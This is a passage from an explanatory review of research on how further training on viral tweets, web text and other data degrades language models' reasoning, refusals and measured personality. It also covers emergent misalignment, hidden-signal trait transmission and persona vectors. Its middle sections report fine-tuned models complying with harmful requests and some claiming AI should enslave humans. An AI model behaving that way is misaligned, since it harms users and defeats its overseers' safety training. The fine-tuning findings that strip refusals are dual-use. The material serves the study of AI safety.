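To tell whether the popular posts were unusually harmful or their control unusually harmless, one needs a neutral text for comparison.

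### Random tweets and ordinary web text

The appendix includes two such texts, a random sample of the tweets and text from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages that developers have often used for pretraining. Xing and colleagues trained on each using the same number of tokens and the same procedure as for the M1 posts, including the instruction tuning afterwards. The table compares these results with those for length and popularity, and each score is followed by the loss relative to the base model.

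| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge, chain of thought | Loss | RULER | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.2 | – | 93.9 | – |
| Long tweets, any popularity | 75.2 | 2.0 | 90.1 | 3.8 |
| Long tweets with no engagement (M1 control) | 72.1 | 5.1 | 89.7 | 4.2 |
| Tweets with no engagement, any length | 70.7 | 6.5 | 83.9 | 10.0 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 10.4 | 76.4 | 17.5 |
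| C4 web text | 66.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 | 3.6 |
| Short tweets, any popularity | 65.2 | 12.0 | 73.2 | 20.7 |
| Short and popular tweets (M1 junk) | 57.2 | 20.0 | 71.0 | 22.9 |
| Popular tweets, any length | 54.1 | 23.1 | 70.2 | 23.7 |

On the reasoning test, ordinary web text lowered Llama's score as much as random tweets did, and each caused about half the loss that M1 junk did. Social media content is therefore not needed to explain about half of the paper's best-known loss, since the same amount of training on cleaned web pages also produces it. The other half, nine or ten points, seems to come from the kind of post that M1 selects.

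The results differ on RULER, where training on C4 web text lowered the score by 3.6 points and training on random tweets lowered it by 17.5. Tweets in general therefore harm long-text skills far more than web pages do. Random tweets caused about three-quarters as much loss as M1 junk, although popular posts supply less than 3% of their tokens. The same pattern appears on the science questions without a chain of thought, where Llama lost 5.9 points after training on M1 junk, 5.2 after random tweets and 2.3 after C4. A company that trained its model on an unfiltered sample of Twitter would see most of this damage without selecting popular posts. Xing and colleagues similarly note that random sampling is closer to how developers would actually scrape the site.

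They interpret the C4 result too favorably to their hypothesis. They write that on reasoning and RULER, C4 "remains much closer to the M1 control than to M1 junk". This is true on RULER, but on the chain-of-thought test, C4 is 5.5 points below the control and 9.4 above the junk, which is roughly in the middle. The M1 control text does relatively little harm on this test, for reasons nobody has explained, so comparing junk with it makes the junk look worse. Junk scores 14.9 points below the M1 control but only 9.6 below random tweets.

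Comparison with random tweets also helps to interpret the results for length and popularity. On the reasoning test, models trained on short tweets score 1.6 points below those trained on random tweets, a difference that chance could easily produce, while models trained on long tweets score 8.4 points above. Most of the ten-point gap for length therefore arises because long tweets do less harm, and short tweets are about as harmful as random ones. Most of the gap for popularity, by contrast, comes from popular posts, which lead to scores 12.7 points below random tweets, while posts with no engagement lead to scores 3.9 points above. This suggests that popular posts do harm this kind of reasoning.

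On RULER, long tweets score 13.7 points above random tweets and short ones only 3.2 below, so the length effect again comes mainly from what long tweets preserve. This agrees with the mixture experiments, in which a modest portion of control text prevented much of the loss. One partial explanation is that predicting the end of a 30-token post requires nothing from thousands of tokens back, so training on such posts does nothing to maintain a model's ability to use distant context. Web pages provide more context to use. But tweets of slightly over 100 tokens are also far shorter than RULER's 4,096-token inputs, and they protected Llama almost as well as C4 did, which this explanation doesn't account for.

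Part of the junk model's initial loss on RULER, which tests the handling of long texts, was a failure to follow instructions. Xing and colleagues tested the M1 models before and after the Alpaca tuning. Before it, the junk model scored 29.6% on RULER and the control scored 80.7%. The tuning reduced that gap from 51 points to 19. On the science questions in ARC-Challenge, answered without a chain of thought, the gap grew slightly, from 5.2 points to 7.1.

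The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs, because it repeats the main conditions with somewhat different results. For pure M1 junk with tuning, ARC-Easy is 72.1% instead of the main table's 70.2%, ARC-Challenge is 40.9% instead of 41.6%, and RULER is 71.8% instead of 71.0%. If these scores come from a second training run, variation of up to two points is normal for this condition, and the larger differences in the table above are too big to be explained by it. Scores for mixtures may vary more, since RULER for half junk and half control text is 85.2% in one table and 80.0% in the other.

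### Vocabulary and repetition

The losses were not caused by the junk text having fewer distinct tokens than the control text. Xing and colleagues used the type-token ratio, the number of distinct tokens divided by the total number of tokens, to test whether viral posts might harm a model by repeating the same words and catchphrases. For M1, the ratio is 0.0353 in the junk and 0.0326 in the control, or about 43,000 and 40,000 distinct tokens in a set of 1.22 million. For M2, the ratio is 0.0364 in both sets.

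The ratio doesn't show which tokens a text contains, though. A text full of chemistry and one full of usernames can have the same number of different tokens. *A Deafening Silence* traced forgetting largely to tokens that were rare in the new text, which suggests that this could matter for a test of school science. Comparing how often scientific words occur in the two sets would show whether it does. Xing and colleagues go further than their measurement allows when they infer that the harm more likely comes from incoherence, unreliable facts or poor reasoning in the posts. They didn't measure any of these in the M1 posts, and they selected the posts without looking at content.

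Repeated posts did not cause the losses either. In M1 junk, 5.1% of posts are exact duplicates, compared with 14.1% in the control. About a fifth of the control posts are near-duplicates, meaning posts that share most of their five-character sequences, by the looser of two thresholds. If repetition caused the losses, the control model would have had larger ones. Under M2, the junk does have more duplicates than the control, but the rates are only 2.6% and 0.5%.

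The M1 junk set holds more posts than a pool of one million should supply. It has too few duplicates for repetition to explain the excess, so the pool was probably larger than the paper describes.

The duplicates in the control set, long tweets that drew no response and recur word for word, probably include many advertisements and automated posts. Few people would call such text good writing, yet it harmed Llama's reasoning less than clean web pages did, so M1 doesn't measure quality in the everyday sense.

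### How strongly the training changed the model

All these comparisons use a learning rate of 0.00001. Xing and colleagues also trained the same models at rates ten times smaller and ten times larger, and found that the size of the losses depends heavily on the learning rate. For this test, they report direct-answer and RULER scores but not chain-of-thought scores.

| Learning rate | ARC-Challenge: junk | Control | RULER: junk | Control |
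|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 46.3 | 50.4 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| 0.00001 | 41.6 | 46.2 | 71.0 | 89.7 |
| 0.0001 | 25.2 | 37.0 | 11.6 | 40.3 |
| Base model | 47.5 | 47.5 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

At the highest learning rate, the junk model does no better than guessing on ARC-Challenge and scores close to zero on RULER. The control model also gets much worse, and its RULER score falls by more than the junk model's did at the standard rate. A large enough update therefore does severe damage whichever tweets the model is trained on.

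At the lowest rate, the junk model scores within about a point of the base model on ARC-Challenge, while the control model scores three points above it. The gap between the junk and control models is 4.1 points, nearly as large as at the standard rate, but it now comes mostly from the control model's improvement rather than from damage to the junk model. On RULER, the junk model still scores 6.3 points below the base model.

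A lower learning rate reduces the damage because the model learns less from the tweets. According to Xing and colleagues, the loss on the training posts started at 4.57 and fell to 3.03 at the lowest learning rate and 2.20 at the highest. This means the geometric mean probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 1% to about 5% at the lowest rate and 11% at the highest. Developers who want a model to learn how people write on Twitter therefore can't avoid the damage just by lowering the learning rate, since they would also lose much of the learning.

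The number of passes through the data matters much less. The junk model's RULER score was 72.3% after one pass and 71.0% after three, so about 94% of the loss came from the first 1.22 million tokens. On ARC-Challenge without a chain of thought, the score fell from a base of 47.5% to 43.8% after one pass and 41.6% after three. Xing and colleagues conclude that the decline is "not simply due to catastrophic forgetting or overfitting". The result is evidence against overfitting, in the sense of memorising posts through repetition, but it provides little evidence about forgetting, which can begin with the first batch of new text.

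The batching method could have favoured the control model. The paper gives a batch size of eight but does not state whether this means eight posts or eight blocks of many posts joined together. If it means posts, the junk model took at least 3.5 times as many training steps as the control, because its data had proportionally more posts for the same number of tokens. If it means blocks of equal length, both models took the same number of steps. The comparison of popular posts with posts that had no engagement largely avoids this problem because the two groups have posts of similar length, and the popular posts still did much more harm.

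The experiment with Llama 3 70B adds little evidence about causes because it had no control model. The 8B model lost 5.2 points on ARC-Challenge after training on random tweets, so the 70B model's 5.1-point loss is about what one would expect from tweets of any kind.

### Why a small, uniform corpus can shift a model

It may seem odd that 1.22 million tokens can undo anything in a model that learned from trillions. The amount of text matters less than whether its effects add up. Suppose each batch $i$ pushes the weights by a gradient $g_i$, made up of a part $\mu$ that all batches share and a part $\varepsilon_i$ that varies at random from batch to batch. After $N$ steps, the weights have moved by

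$$\theta_N-\theta_0=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_N-\theta_0\rVert^2=\eta^2\left(N^2\lVert\mu\rVert^2+N\sigma^2\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma^2$ the average squared size of the varying part. Over 100 steps, the shared part carries the weights 100 times as far as a single step would, and the varying part only about 10 times as far because most of it cancels out. The real optimiser rescales the gradients, and the gradients change as the model learns, so this is a simplification. It does explain why uniform text is so effective. A varied corpus pulls the model in many directions. A corpus made entirely of tweets keeps pushing it the same way, toward brief, casual messages that have nothing to do with whatever came before.

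How much of an old skill the model loses then depends on whether the new text exercises it. Web pages resemble the text that Llama first learned from and contain fairly long connected passages, which could be why C4 hardly affects RULER. Neither web pages nor tweets contain many examples of an assistant working through a question step by step. Llama learned to do that in a later stage of training, and training on plain text of any kind may weaken the habit. This would explain why C4 and random tweets caused equal losses on the chain-of-thought test, but not why viral posts caused a loss ten points larger, unless viral posts weaken the habit more.

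The training loss gives a partial measure of the shift. For a given set of tweets, it equals a fixed amount that reflects how unpredictable the tweets are, plus the divergence between the tweets and the model's predictions:

$$L = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of next tokens in the tweets, $H(p)$ is its entropy, and $q$ is the model's prediction. Because $H(p)$ doesn't change during training, the fall from 4.57 to 2.20 at the highest learning rate is entirely a fall in divergence, so it measures how much closer the model's predictions came to $p$. Measuring how far the model moved from its starting point would instead require comparing the original and retrained models' predictions on other text, such as science questions.

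Xing and colleagues attribute the lasting losses to "representational drift", but their only evidence for it is test scores. They matched the amount of text between conditions but not how much each text changed the model. If viral tweets are less predictable to Llama, they would change it more per token and so do more damage. Training on C4 or control tweets until the model had changed by the same amount would show whether the damage comes from something specific to viral posts or only from their being less predictable.

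### "Garbage in, garbage out"

When the paper appeared, many readers thought the result was obvious. In a Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage, one commenter asked whether it was "just garbage in garbage out with an attention grabbing title", and another said that making a model worse is very easy. Others defended the work. One replied that many models tolerate some kinds of error, and that the useful question is which errors do harm, how common they have to be, and why.

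Xing and colleagues answer the objection in the current version of the paper. They argue that their contribution is to identify a particular kind of harmful text, show how the harm appears in the model's answers, and test how long it lasts. They add that M1 does not measure quality as people usually define it, so nobody could have known in advance that the posts it selected would be harmful.

The results support that reply in one respect, since a developer evidently can't tell how much damage text will do just from knowing that it is garbage. M1 junk did much more harm than M2 junk, although the old saying would suggest the opposite, because M2 junk consists of clickbait, spam and unsupported claims. The saying also gives no reason to expect a ten-point loss from cleaned web pages, or a smaller loss from long tweets that are often duplicates.

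The reply is less convincing about what makes M1 special. In an appendix, Xing and colleagues concede that M1 partly depends on meaning, because longer posts tend to say more and GPT-4o-mini was more likely to call them high-quality. They also describe viral junk as "uniquely harmful", which doesn't fit the finding that random tweets cause most of the same loss on RULER. Neither the saying nor ordinary forgetting explains the chain-of-thought result for popular posts well, but that result rests on a few training runs of one model.

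The paper had not been peer reviewed when Fortune (2025) covered it on 22 October 2025. The Conference on Language Modeling has since accepted it, but conference reviewers don't normally repeat the experiments. We know of no independent replication or published rebuttal, although one may exist. Repeating the work would take little compute, since each model trains on fewer than four million tokens. The most informative version would train several models on popular tweets and random tweets of the same length, starting with the two larger Qwen models that lost so little.

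## Changes in safety and character

The viral posts that weakened Llama 3 8B's reasoning also made it more willing to help with harmful requests. Its score for psychopathy on a personality test rose from about 2 to 76 out of 100. The personality result attracted press attention, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in *Just like humans, AI can get ‘brain rot’ from low-quality text* that brain rot brought out a model's "darkest traits". However, much of the loss of refusals also occurs after training on text that few people would call junk, and psychopathy rose this sharply in only one of the four models.

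### Refusals in the Twitter experiment

Xing and colleagues tested refusals using harmful instructions from AdvBench and people's attempts to draw harmful answers out of a model, taken from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4o rated every response for harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 100. They give no formula, but nearly all their scores are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if the researchers rounded each average rating to two decimals and multiplied it by 20. In that case, a model that refused everything would score 20 rather than zero.

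These are the scores for Llama 3 8B after training on different texts. A higher score means more compliance, and a dash means the researchers reported no score.

| Text used for further training | AdvBench risk | HH-RLHF risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.4 | 57.2 |
| Long tweets, any popularity | 61.2 | – |
| Tweets with no engagement, any length | 64.8 | – |
| Long tweets with no engagement (M1 control) | 68.0 | 63.4 |
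| Popular tweets, any length | 71.2 | – |
| C4 web text | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 | 67.8 |
| High-quality tweets (M2 control) | 83.8 | 61.8 |
| M2 junk | 84.4 | 70.2 |
| Short and popular tweets (M1 junk) | 88.8 | 70.8 |
| Short tweets, any popularity | 89.8 | – |

M1 junk raised the AdvBench score by 27.4 points. Cleaned web text (C4) raised it by half as much, and random tweets by four-fifths as much. Tweets that GPT-4o-mini had classed as high-quality did as much harm as random tweets, and raised the score only 0.6 points less than tweets it had classed as junk (M2 junk). On HH-RLHF, however, the M2 junk model scored 8.4 points above its control, so whether the content of the tweets matters depends on which harmful requests are tested.

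Tweet length affected refusals far more than popularity did. Llama scored 28.6 points higher on AdvBench after training on short tweets than on long ones, but only 6.4 points higher after training on popular tweets than on tweets with no engagement. Popular tweets damaged reasoning the most, yet they damaged refusals less than a random sample did. This counts against treating brain rot as a single condition with several symptoms, because the property of the text that best predicts one loss predicts another poorly.

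It is unclear why short posts should weaken refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research which found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Those tokens, such as "I can't" or "Sure", usually indicate whether the model will go on to refuse or help. For the same number of tokens, the short tweets contain more than three times as many openings as the long ones, so they may do more to change how the model starts a response. This may be part of the explanation, but Xing and colleagues did not test it.

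Safety declines unevenly as the share of junk data rises. Under M1, Llama's AdvBench risk score is 68.0 with no junk, 68.6 with 20% and 89.0 with 50%, after which more junk makes little difference. The other models started from very different levels.

| Model | AdvBench: base | M1 control | M1 junk | M2 control | M2 junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
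| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.8 | 43.2 | 44.4 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 67.0 | 71.2 | 88.0 | 74.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.2 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 33.8 | 26.2 |

Under M1, every junk model complied more than its control on both tests. The gap averaged 11.6 points on AdvBench and 6.3 on HH-RLHF, and the paired comparison used for the ability scores gives $p$-values of about 0.08 and 0.04. So the evidence that viral posts weaken refusals is about as strong as the evidence that they weaken reasoning.

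Single scores are less trustworthy. Qwen2.5 7B scored 61.0 on AdvBench after training on a mixture with 80% M1 junk but only 44.4 after pure junk. This drop makes no sense as an effect of junk and probably reflects chance in training. Under M2, the average AdvBench gap is only one point, and Qwen3 4B complied less after junk than after high-quality posts.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals too

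Researchers knew by 2023 that ordinary training data can make a model less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) collected 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. They had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5 and reported the share that received a 5. They fine-tuned two assistants on public datasets of everyday requests and answers, with one pass through each dataset.

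| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Deliberately harmful data did much more damage with far fewer examples. After five passes through just ten harmful examples, harmfulness rates were 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. With the benign data, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. Both models also became especially willing to help with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

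Xing and colleagues also used Alpaca to tune all their models, including the base model. Their batches of 16 were much smaller than the 128 that Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2, so this tuning alone probably weakened the base model's refusals. The base model's AdvBench score of 61.4 corresponds to an average rating of about 3.1 out of 5, which is high for an assistant with safety training. Xing and colleagues report no safety score for Meta's original release, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from Alpaca.

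Xing and colleagues argue that their finding differs from the earlier one because Qi and colleagues used data unlike pretraining text, while tweets are common in pretraining corpora. Training on C4, which is typical pretraining text, raised Llama's AdvBench score by 13.8 points. This result supports their argument, but it also weakens the case that junk is the main cause.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that newer models also become substantially more harmful after one pass through Dolly. Their harmfulness scores on StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1, were 0.300 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 0.204 for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct and 0.224 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. Pruned versions of the models, with some weights removed before the same training, scored only 0.036, 0.083 and 0.153. This suggests that a limited part of the network produces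 much of the harmful output.

Studies disagree about whether longer training further reduces safety. Qi and colleagues found that additional passes through Alpaca did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate, perhaps because an overfitted model also gives poor answers to harmful requests. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the rate rose steadily with each additional pass, though less for mathematics and code than for harmful examples.

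Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data has this effect because of catastrophic forgetting, or a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also describes an "elasticity" effect, in which a model quickly slips back toward its pretrained behaviour because it learned from far more pretraining data than safety data. This would fit the C4 result well, since more text like the pretraining data should speed up the return. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that benign training disrupts a mechanism that routes harmful requests to a refusal. If the rest of the safety training survives, refusals should be easy both to lose and to restore.

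Examples with harmless content also differ in how much damage they do, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that researchers can identify the individual examples that do the most. A filter for offensive or badly written text is not designed to remove them.

### How TRAIT scores personality

Xing and colleagues measured personality with TRAIT, a test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions introduced in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024). TRAIT builds on two short questionnaires for people. One covers the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other covers the "dark triad" of narcissism (inflated self-importance), Machiavellianism (cold manipulation of others) and psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse).

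A questionnaire for people might ask how far they agree with "I am talkative". A model can give any answer to that, so TRAIT turns such statements into choices in particular situations. The statements were first expanded into about 1,600 more detailed descriptions. For each description, 20 everyday situations were drawn from a large database of common-sense knowledge, and GPT-4 selected the five most relevant and wrote a scenario and question for each.

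In an invented example of a psychopathy question, a friend calls in tears because her dog has died. The model can choose to stay on the line, offer to visit, say it was only a dog, or hang up and watch a film. The last two answers would count toward psychopathy, and the model's score for the trait is the percentage of its answers that count toward it.

### The "dark traits" in each model

Llama's psychopathy score is the most striking number in the paper's personality results. The other three models show nothing like it.

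| Model | Psychopathy: base | M1 control | M1 junk | M2 control | M2 junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 | 25.8 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Even in Llama, the M1 control posts also produced about half of the rise. Xing and colleagues report no TRAIT scores for C4 or random tweets, so we don't know whether ordinary web text would have had the same effect.

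After training on junk, in this case viral tweets, Qwen3 4B's psychopathy score fell from 21.5 to 2.1 and its Machiavellianism score from 48.0 to 26.1, while its agreeableness rose from 55.9 to 79.2 and its conscientiousness from 53.1 to 90.6. Its scores changed similarly after training on each of the other tweet mixtures, whatever their quality. The most likely explanation is that the base model, which was built to reason at length before answering, was bad at picking an option directly, so many of its choices were close to arbitrary and several of its scores were near 50. Some of the tweet training also improved its answers to easy science questions, which fits this explanation.

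Comparing each junk model with its control avoids this problem. The table gives the junk model's score minus the control model's under M1.

| Trait | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | +36.0 | +0.8 | +7.8 | +1.3 |
| Narcissism | +25.1 | −0.9 | +10.1 | +7.9 |
| Machiavellianism | +9.3 | −2.3 | −2.3 | +8.1 |
| Agreeableness | −11.0 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −2.6 |

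The narcissism results support the headline claim better than the psychopathy results do, since narcissism rose by about eight points or more in three of the four models. Agreeableness fell in all four, but by less than three points in every model except Llama. Machiavellianism rose in two models and fell in the other two. Qwen2.5 7B, the model closest to Llama in size, showed no darkening of character.

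Llama's scores vary too unevenly with the share of junk to suggest a simple causal effect. Under M1, its psychopathy score was 39.7 with no junk, 39.3 with 20%, 29.4 with 50%, 74.1 with 80% and 75.7 with pure junk. Under M2, the score was lowest, at 9.3, with 80% junk, and was 46.1 with pure junk. Narcissism under M1 followed a more regular pattern, rising slowly from 21.9 with no junk to 28.3 with 80%, then jumping to 47.0 with pure junk.

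Some traits changed in ways most people would welcome. After M1 junk, Llama's openness rose from 52.5 to 70.1 and its extraversion from 26.4 to 54.1, while its neuroticism fell from 33.5 to 28.7. The control posts raised openness just as much and lowered neuroticism further, so these changes aren't specific to junk. M2 junk made Llama more agreeable than the M2 control did (82.0 compared with 70.6), and slightly less narcissistic and Machiavellian.

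The tone of the posts, which Xing and colleagues suggest as a possible cause, doesn't explain these scores well. M1 junk was somewhat more toxic than its control by an automatic classifier's scores (0.052 against 0.031) and contained more anger and insults, which fits the rise in dark traits. But M2 junk exceeded its control in toxicity by a wider margin (0.054 against 0.017), yet Llama's narcissism and Machiavellianism fell.

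### What a multiple-choice test can say about character

Xing and colleagues defend TRAIT by arguing that it tests decisions in concrete situations instead of asking a model to describe itself, and that its varied scenarios make the scores robust to changes in the prompt. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* reports that TRAIT was more valid and reliable than earlier personality tests for language models, and that prompting rarely produced high psychopathy scores. A psychopathy score of 75.7 is therefore unusual for these models.

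Llama changed how it chose between the options, and this change was partly separate from the change in its refusals. Random guessing can't explain its psychopathy score, because a model that guessed would have scored nearer the middle on every trait, and the junk-trained Llama still scored 89.8 on conscientiousness. Weaker refusals don't fully explain the score either. With half junk and half control posts, Llama's AdvBench risk was already 89.0, but its psychopathy score was only 29.4.

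Llama's TRAIT result is best read as a change in test answers whose practical meaning is unknown. Saying that the model acquired a psychopathic character goes further, because in a person the word describes a lasting pattern in how they treat others. TRAIT records which prewritten option a model selects. A model might select the callous option and still write a kind reply to a grieving user, or do the reverse. Xing and colleagues did not compare the TRAIT scores with the models' behaviour in open conversation.

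### Emergent misalignment from narrow training

A separate line of research did look at open conversation. In February 2025, the preprint *Emergent Misalignment* reported that training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. A later version with further experiments appeared in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

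Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used GPT-4o to assess whether each answer was harmful and discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a later model.

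The control experiments suggest that bad content is not enough to produce this effect. Models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the model learns from the intent the examples imply. Someone who secretly hands over dangerous code is acting with malice or contempt, and the model generalises from that to other situations.

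Viral tweets rarely show an assistant betraying a user, so there is little reason to expect the same effect from them. Broad misalignment also looks different from compliance with harmful requests. Models trained on insecure code typically still refuse explicitly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests do not show the same broad misalignment. AdvBench measures compliance, so Llama's high score doesn't imply that it would recommend violence unprompted.

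Betley and colleagues cite work in which broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of a mixture of harmful and benign examples. They found much less misalignment in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so stronger models seem more susceptible. The Twitter results don't show this pattern, since the half-billion-parameter Qwen model lost far more of its refusals when trained on M1 junk than the 7-billion-parameter one.

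Most datasets in this research are at least partly synthetic, which limits what they reveal about web text. Betley and colleagues mention one study that used incorrect answers written by people. These answers also caused broad misalignment, but the misalignment was strongly correlated with incoherence. If that holds for other human writing, poor web text may make models less coherent as well as misaligned.

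Researchers can't always detect the risk by reading the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment. A quality filter that judges the visible content of text would not have caught these sequences.

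### Persona vectors as a forecast

It would be useful to know before training whether a set of texts will change a model's character. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one way to attempt this. They rest on the finding that a trait such as malice corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find that direction automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. One collects a set $P$ of responses that show the trait and a set $N$ that do not, and subtracts the average activations:

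$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for response $x$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait if $\alpha$ is positive and suppresses it if $\alpha$ is negative. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting such vectors during or after training changes the level of emergent misalignment.

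To make a forecast, one can compare the training text with what the model would have written itself:

$$s = \left(\bar{h}_{\text{data}}-\bar{h}_{\text{model}}\right)\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $s$ is large and positive, the training text lies further along the trait's direction than the model's own responses, so training on that text should push the model in that direction. This comparison suits request-and-answer pairs better than tweets, because a tweet doesn't answer a request and so has no obvious model response to compare it with.

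Related evidence suggests that such changes are partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards. It also found moderate to high similarity between how training shifted the activations on the training prompts and how it shifted them on the test questions. The result therefore depends on the starting model as well as the data, which may be why the same tweets changed Llama so much and Qwen2.5 7B so little.

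Persona vectors could also help check the TRAIT scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes later work that extracted ten vectors for the Big Five, one for each end of each trait. If junk training also moved Llama's activations along the low-agreeableness direction, the fall in its agreeableness score would be more convincing.

### Choosing or keeping bad text in pretraining

All the experiments so far in this section start with a pretrained model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the pretraining text instead. They wanted to know what models learn from the many documents that describe AI systems, including predictions that AI will deceive or harm people, so they pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora with different amounts of such text.

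Tice and colleagues found that adding more synthetic documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding more documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, weakened both effects but did not remove them. Because the experiment varied what the documents described, it shows that subject matter can affect a model's behaviour independently of writing quality. A quality filter would not remove a gloomy but well-written essay about AI, even though training on it could do harm.

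*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Its researchers pretrained a series of models with increasing amounts of toxic text, then applied several detoxification methods to each. Before detoxification, the models trained on toxic text produced more of it. However, they were also better at recognising toxicity, and it was easier to reduce in their output.

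The proposed reason is that, with more examples of toxicity, the model develops internal features for it that are less entangled with other features. Suppose $t$ is the direction for toxicity and $f$ is the unit-length direction for a useful feature, such as frankness about illness. Subtracting $\alpha t$ from the activations changes the amount of $f$ by $-\alpha\, t\cdot f$. This removes some frankness if the two directions overlap, but none if they are at right angles, because $t\cdot f$ is then zero.

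### Why the results can coexist

The studies differ in when the model is trained on low-quality text, how much of that text they use, and whether training in good behaviour follows.

| Study | When the model reads the text | What follows | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | After safety training | Nothing | Refusals weaken, even after harmless data |
| Xing and colleagues | After safety training | Tuning on Alpaca | Refusals weaken, most after short tweets |
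| Betley and colleagues | After safety training, in the main experiments | Nothing | Broad misalignment after insecure code |
| Tice and colleagues | During pretraining | Post-training | Effects of text about AI weaken but persist |
| *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* | During pretraining | Detoxification | Toxicity is higher at first but easier to reduce |

The order of training probably explains most of the contrast between the Twitter experiment and the toxic-text experiment. Llama had already learned to refuse before it was trained on tweets. It was then trained only on Alpaca's everyday requests, which had weakened refusals in the earlier study. A model pretrained on toxic text has no refusals to lose, and later training can build on what it has learned about toxicity, so toxic text could be useful early in training even though it could be harmful late in training.

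In both pretraining studies, bad text made the model worse before any correction, but the studies differ on its effect afterwards. The kind of text may explain this difference. A model has to recognize insults to avoid them, so examples of insults can help. A document that describes AI systems as treacherous teaches the model to associate AI with treachery, and an assistant that identifies as an AI may then act that way. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of text under the same training.

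The amount of bad data matters even when good training follows. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports that toxicity can become harder to control if pretraining includes too much toxic text, and it leaves the best amount an open question. The Twitter experiment used far less text in total, but at the highest dose, all of the continual pretraining data was junk.

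## Comparisons of models pretrained on better and worse text

Most research on text quality trains models from scratch on differently filtered corpora and compares them on tasks outside the training text. Because these models start with no abilities to lose, the comparisons mainly show how much each corpus teaches. They are only indirect evidence of whether poor text damages a model that has already been trained. Some recent experiments have added poor text to a good corpus, which should make models worse if poor text is harmful in itself.

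### A fixed recipe

*DataComp-LM* is one of the most careful studies with this design. It compares ways of filtering a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at five scales, each with a fixed model size and number of training tokens. The smallest scale trains a model with 412 million weights on 8.2 billion tokens, and the largest trains one with 6.9 billion weights on 276 billion tokens.

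Their main measure, called Core, averages 22 tasks. It rescales the accuracy $a$ on each task by the accuracy $c$ that guessing would give:

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

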